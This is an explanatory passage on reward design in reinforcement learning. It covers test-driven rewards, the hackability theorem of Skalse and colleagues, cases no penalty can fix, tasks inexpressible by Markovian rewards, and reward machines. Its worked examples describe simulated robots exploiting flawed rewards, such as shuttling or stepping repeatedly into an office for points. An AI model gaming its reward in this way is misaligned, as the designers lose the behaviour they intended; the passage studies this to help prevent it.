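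### Testing whole runs

People tend to judge moves one at a time, but an agent tries to maximise its total reward over many moves. Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, avoid this mismatch by having the designer write tests for complete runs. A *pass-fail test* states a requirement, and an *indicative test* gives a number that helps the agent improve. For the corridor robot, a pass-fail test might require it to touch both walls within twelve moves. Shuttling would fail this test, however many points it earned under List B.

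A program has to turn the tests into rewards for single steps, because the learning algorithm needs them. It compares pairs of runs as follows:

1. If both runs pass every pass-fail test, they are equally good.
2. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass equally many, the one that passes the harder test is better, judged by how often earlier runs passed it.
4. If they are still level, the indicative tests decide, starting with the one on which the agent has made the least progress.

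This is a lexicographic comparison, but the program works out the order of the tests during training. A neural network then learns to assign each run a return that agrees with the comparisons, and a second network splits this return into rewards for each step.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that already had carefully handwritten rewards. With their main learning algorithm, the method matched or beat those rewards, although learning was slower at first. With another common algorithm, it did about as well on several tasks and clearly worse on others.

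One task was to make a two-legged walker run at a speed of 8 while holding its torso upright and above a height of 1.2. The handwritten reward was

(3 × height + upright)/4 × (5 × speed + 1)/6,

where each term is a score that reaches 1 when the robot meets the target. Height counts three times as much as uprightness, yet the trained robot stayed upright and ran too low. The formula allows such a trade. If the robot is upright, a height score of 1 with a speed score of 0.8 gives 0.83, while a height score of 0.8 with a speed score of 1 gives 0.85. The robot trained on tests ran just as fast and met both other requirements, but its movements were less steady.

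The comparison doesn't rank a better run above one that already passes every test, so an untested quality such as steadiness can suffer. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test for that quality, which is also how Xie and colleagues patched the rules in Logic-RL, but this works only for problems somebody has noticed. The comparison rule is also a heuristic. Yu and colleagues' theorem shows that training moves towards passing runs if runs closer to passing every test have a higher learned return, but the program can't measure that closeness and has to estimate it.

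### When one reward can safely replace another

A written reward always stands in for what the designer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a substitute is completely safe. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and raising the return under one reward can never lower it under the other.

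Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the written reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the written reward and the owner's form a hackable pair, because the written one ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms and the owner's doesn't. If the written reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, at least when the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned.

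This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, averages 0.6 under both the written reward and the owner's. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 under the written reward and 1.5 under the owner's. The two rewards therefore rank these robots in opposite orders.

The main theorem shows this almost always happens. Suppose the possible policies include some policy and every slight variation of its action probabilities. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

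This is because a policy's return is a sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. If two such sums don't rise in exactly the same direction, some small change in behaviour increases one and decreases the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain such small variations.

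If there are finitely many policies, for example because the agent never acts at random, a safe substitute that isn't merely equivalent does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar result for models of the environment. When the agent can choose from a large set of policies, an imperfect simulator will rank some pair of them the wrong way round, unless its errors never affect the ranking or it makes all policies look equal. A designer who solves a small version of a task may therefore have a correct list but a faulty simulator.

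### How strict the theorem is

The theorem sounds more alarming than it is, because a single pair of misordered policies makes two rewards hackable, even if no agent would ever learn either policy. Take List A and a shorter version without the −1 for pushing at the wall. Patrolling is best under both. Now compare a robot that turns on the spot for ever with one that tries to patrol but, at each contact, pushes at the wall with a probability of 90% before it turns:

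| Policy, starting from contact | List A | List A without the −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on the spot | 0 | 0 |
| Patrols but usually pushes at the wall | −3.88 | 2.69 |
| Patrols | 7.87 | 7.87 |

The lists disagree about the first two policies, so they are hackable, although an agent that finds the best policy will patrol under either.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward undervalues solving climate change. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a simplified reward can never mislead. They conclude that people should use a reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy itself before deploying it.

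*Correlated Proxies* uses a less strict definition, in which reward hacking occurs only if the trained policy earns less true reward than an ordinary starting policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, the rewards their method repairs with feedback aren't hackable in this sense. But the starting policy can be easy to beat. If List A is the true reward, a robot that picks its three moves at random earns at most 3.33, while shuttling earns 4.74. With that robot as the starting policy, an agent trained on List B wouldn't count as hacking its reward, even though it never crosses the corridor.

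### A choice that no penalty can reverse

So far, the designer could always have written a better list. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give an example where changing the penalty doesn't help. An agent has to reach a goal worth 1 without touching a bad state, such as a collision, and chooses between two actions:

- The first always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal.
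- The second reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in a bad state for ever.

The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of a clean run. That chance is zero for the first action, so the second is always the right choice. Let the discount factor be 0.8 and the penalty for each step in a bad state be r. Getting stuck then costs r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, and the agent prefers the second action if

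0.8(1 − p) − 5pr > 0.8 − r, or r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the bracket is negative and no penalty works, because the list penalises every step in a bad state, whereas the designer cares whether there are any such steps. The second action leads to 1.5 discounted steps in a bad state on average, compared with one for the first, so a larger penalty only makes the first action look better.

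The result depends on giving every bad state the same penalty. A designer could get the right choice by penalising only the bad state on the first route, but would have to work out that choice first, and the penalties wouldn't carry over to a different environment.

### Tasks beyond any list of current states and actions

Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can't be expressed even by a list with a separate reward for every state and action. One example is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, no matter which direction. Four policies do this, one for each direction, and no such list can make exactly those four better than all others.

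A smaller case shows why. A robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and should play music in exactly one of them. Write MS for playing music in the first room and silence in the second, and so on. Each policy's return is one amount for what the robot does in the first room plus another for the second, so

return(MS) + return(SM) = return(MM) + return(SS).

MS and SM can't both have higher returns than MM and SS, because the two pairs have the same total return. If the task were to play music in *at least* one room, a reward for music would work, since it makes SS the worst policy. The acceptable policies would have different returns, which is fine as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

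Not every such failure is interesting. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another example from Abel and colleagues, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, but they behave identically.

Still, these cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions, and found that under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks were inexpressible. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer tasks a reward could express. In a world with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four non-random policies.

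In a small world, designers can find out whether any rewards express a task. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues starts from a set of acceptable policies and calculates how often each visits every state. It does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and the other policies a lower one, with the largest possible margin between them. If the largest margin is zero, no such rewards exist. The search is efficient only if rewards can take any value. If they must come from a fixed set, like the 1, 3 and 5 of the household robot's interface, the problem can become computationally intractable.

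*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which Markovian rewards can express tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and tasks that depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does.

### Adding memory with reward machines

In the example from Littman and colleagues, one bit of memory is enough. If the agent's state records whether it has touched a bad state, the list can reward reaching the goal only when it hasn't. The first action then earns nothing and the second earns 0.8(1 − p) on average, so the second is better for every p below 1, without any penalty.

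A *reward machine* adds memory through a small diagram of stages, with events that move the task from one stage to another and a reward for each such move. Suppose a robot has to carry parcels, one at a time, from a mailroom to an office three moves away, and its state is only its position. If entering the office gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a robot in the office can get a return of 4.74 by stepping out and back in forever. Fetching and delivering parcels gives a reward of 1 every six moves, for a return of only 1.26. A policy based on position alone couldn't deliver the parcels reliably anyway, because between the two rooms the robot has to go one way with a parcel and the other way without one.

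This reward machine has two stages:

| Stage | Event | Reward | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a parcel | Enters the mailroom | 0 | Carrying a parcel |
| Waiting for a parcel | Enters the office | 0 | Waiting for a parcel |
| Carrying a parcel | Enters the mailroom | 0 | Carrying a parcel |
| Carrying a parcel | Enters the office | 1 | Waiting for a parcel |

The agent now learns a value for each combination of position and stage. Stepping in and out of the office without a parcel earns nothing, so delivering parcels is the best policy. Each line of the table is still an ordinary entry, but its condition includes the stage.

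Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2002), in *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, use the same idea for planning. They use a formal logic to describe rewards that depend on the past, and a program adds the necessary memory to the state. A policy for the enlarged task earns exactly as much in the original task, so solving the enlarged task also solves the original. But each yes-or-no fact that the agent has to remember can double the number of states, so ten could multiply it by 1,024. Their method therefore builds only the states that the planner explores.

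Littman and colleagues also generate the memory from logical formulas, but found that ordinary logic is too strict for a learner. If the task is to stay in a good state *for ever*, an action that fails once in a billion steps is worthless compared with one that always succeeds, yet a learner can't tell them apart in any fixed number of trials. In their version, each requirement has a small chance of expiring at every step, much as discounting reduces the weight of the distant future.

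Zhou and Li note that these diagrams are cumbersome to design and hard to understand once they grow, and that choosing how many points each event should earn remains a problem even with memory. If only the final event earns a reward, the agent may take very long to find it. But if earlier events earn rewards too, the agent may spend a long time during training on a detour that collects them.

Potentials can help here as well. Suppose the robot can also put a parcel back, which returns it to the waiting stage. A plain reward of 0.5 for collecting a parcel would let the robot earn reward forever by picking up and putting back the same one. If the designer instead gives the carrying stage a potential of 0.5, picking a parcel up earns 0.45 and putting it back loses 0.5. If the robot puts it back one move later, that loss is discounted to 0.45 and cancels the gain.

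The machine also depends on detecting the right events. The one in the table moves to the carrying stage whenever the robot enters the mailroom, so it would reward the robot for a delivery even if the shelf had been empty.
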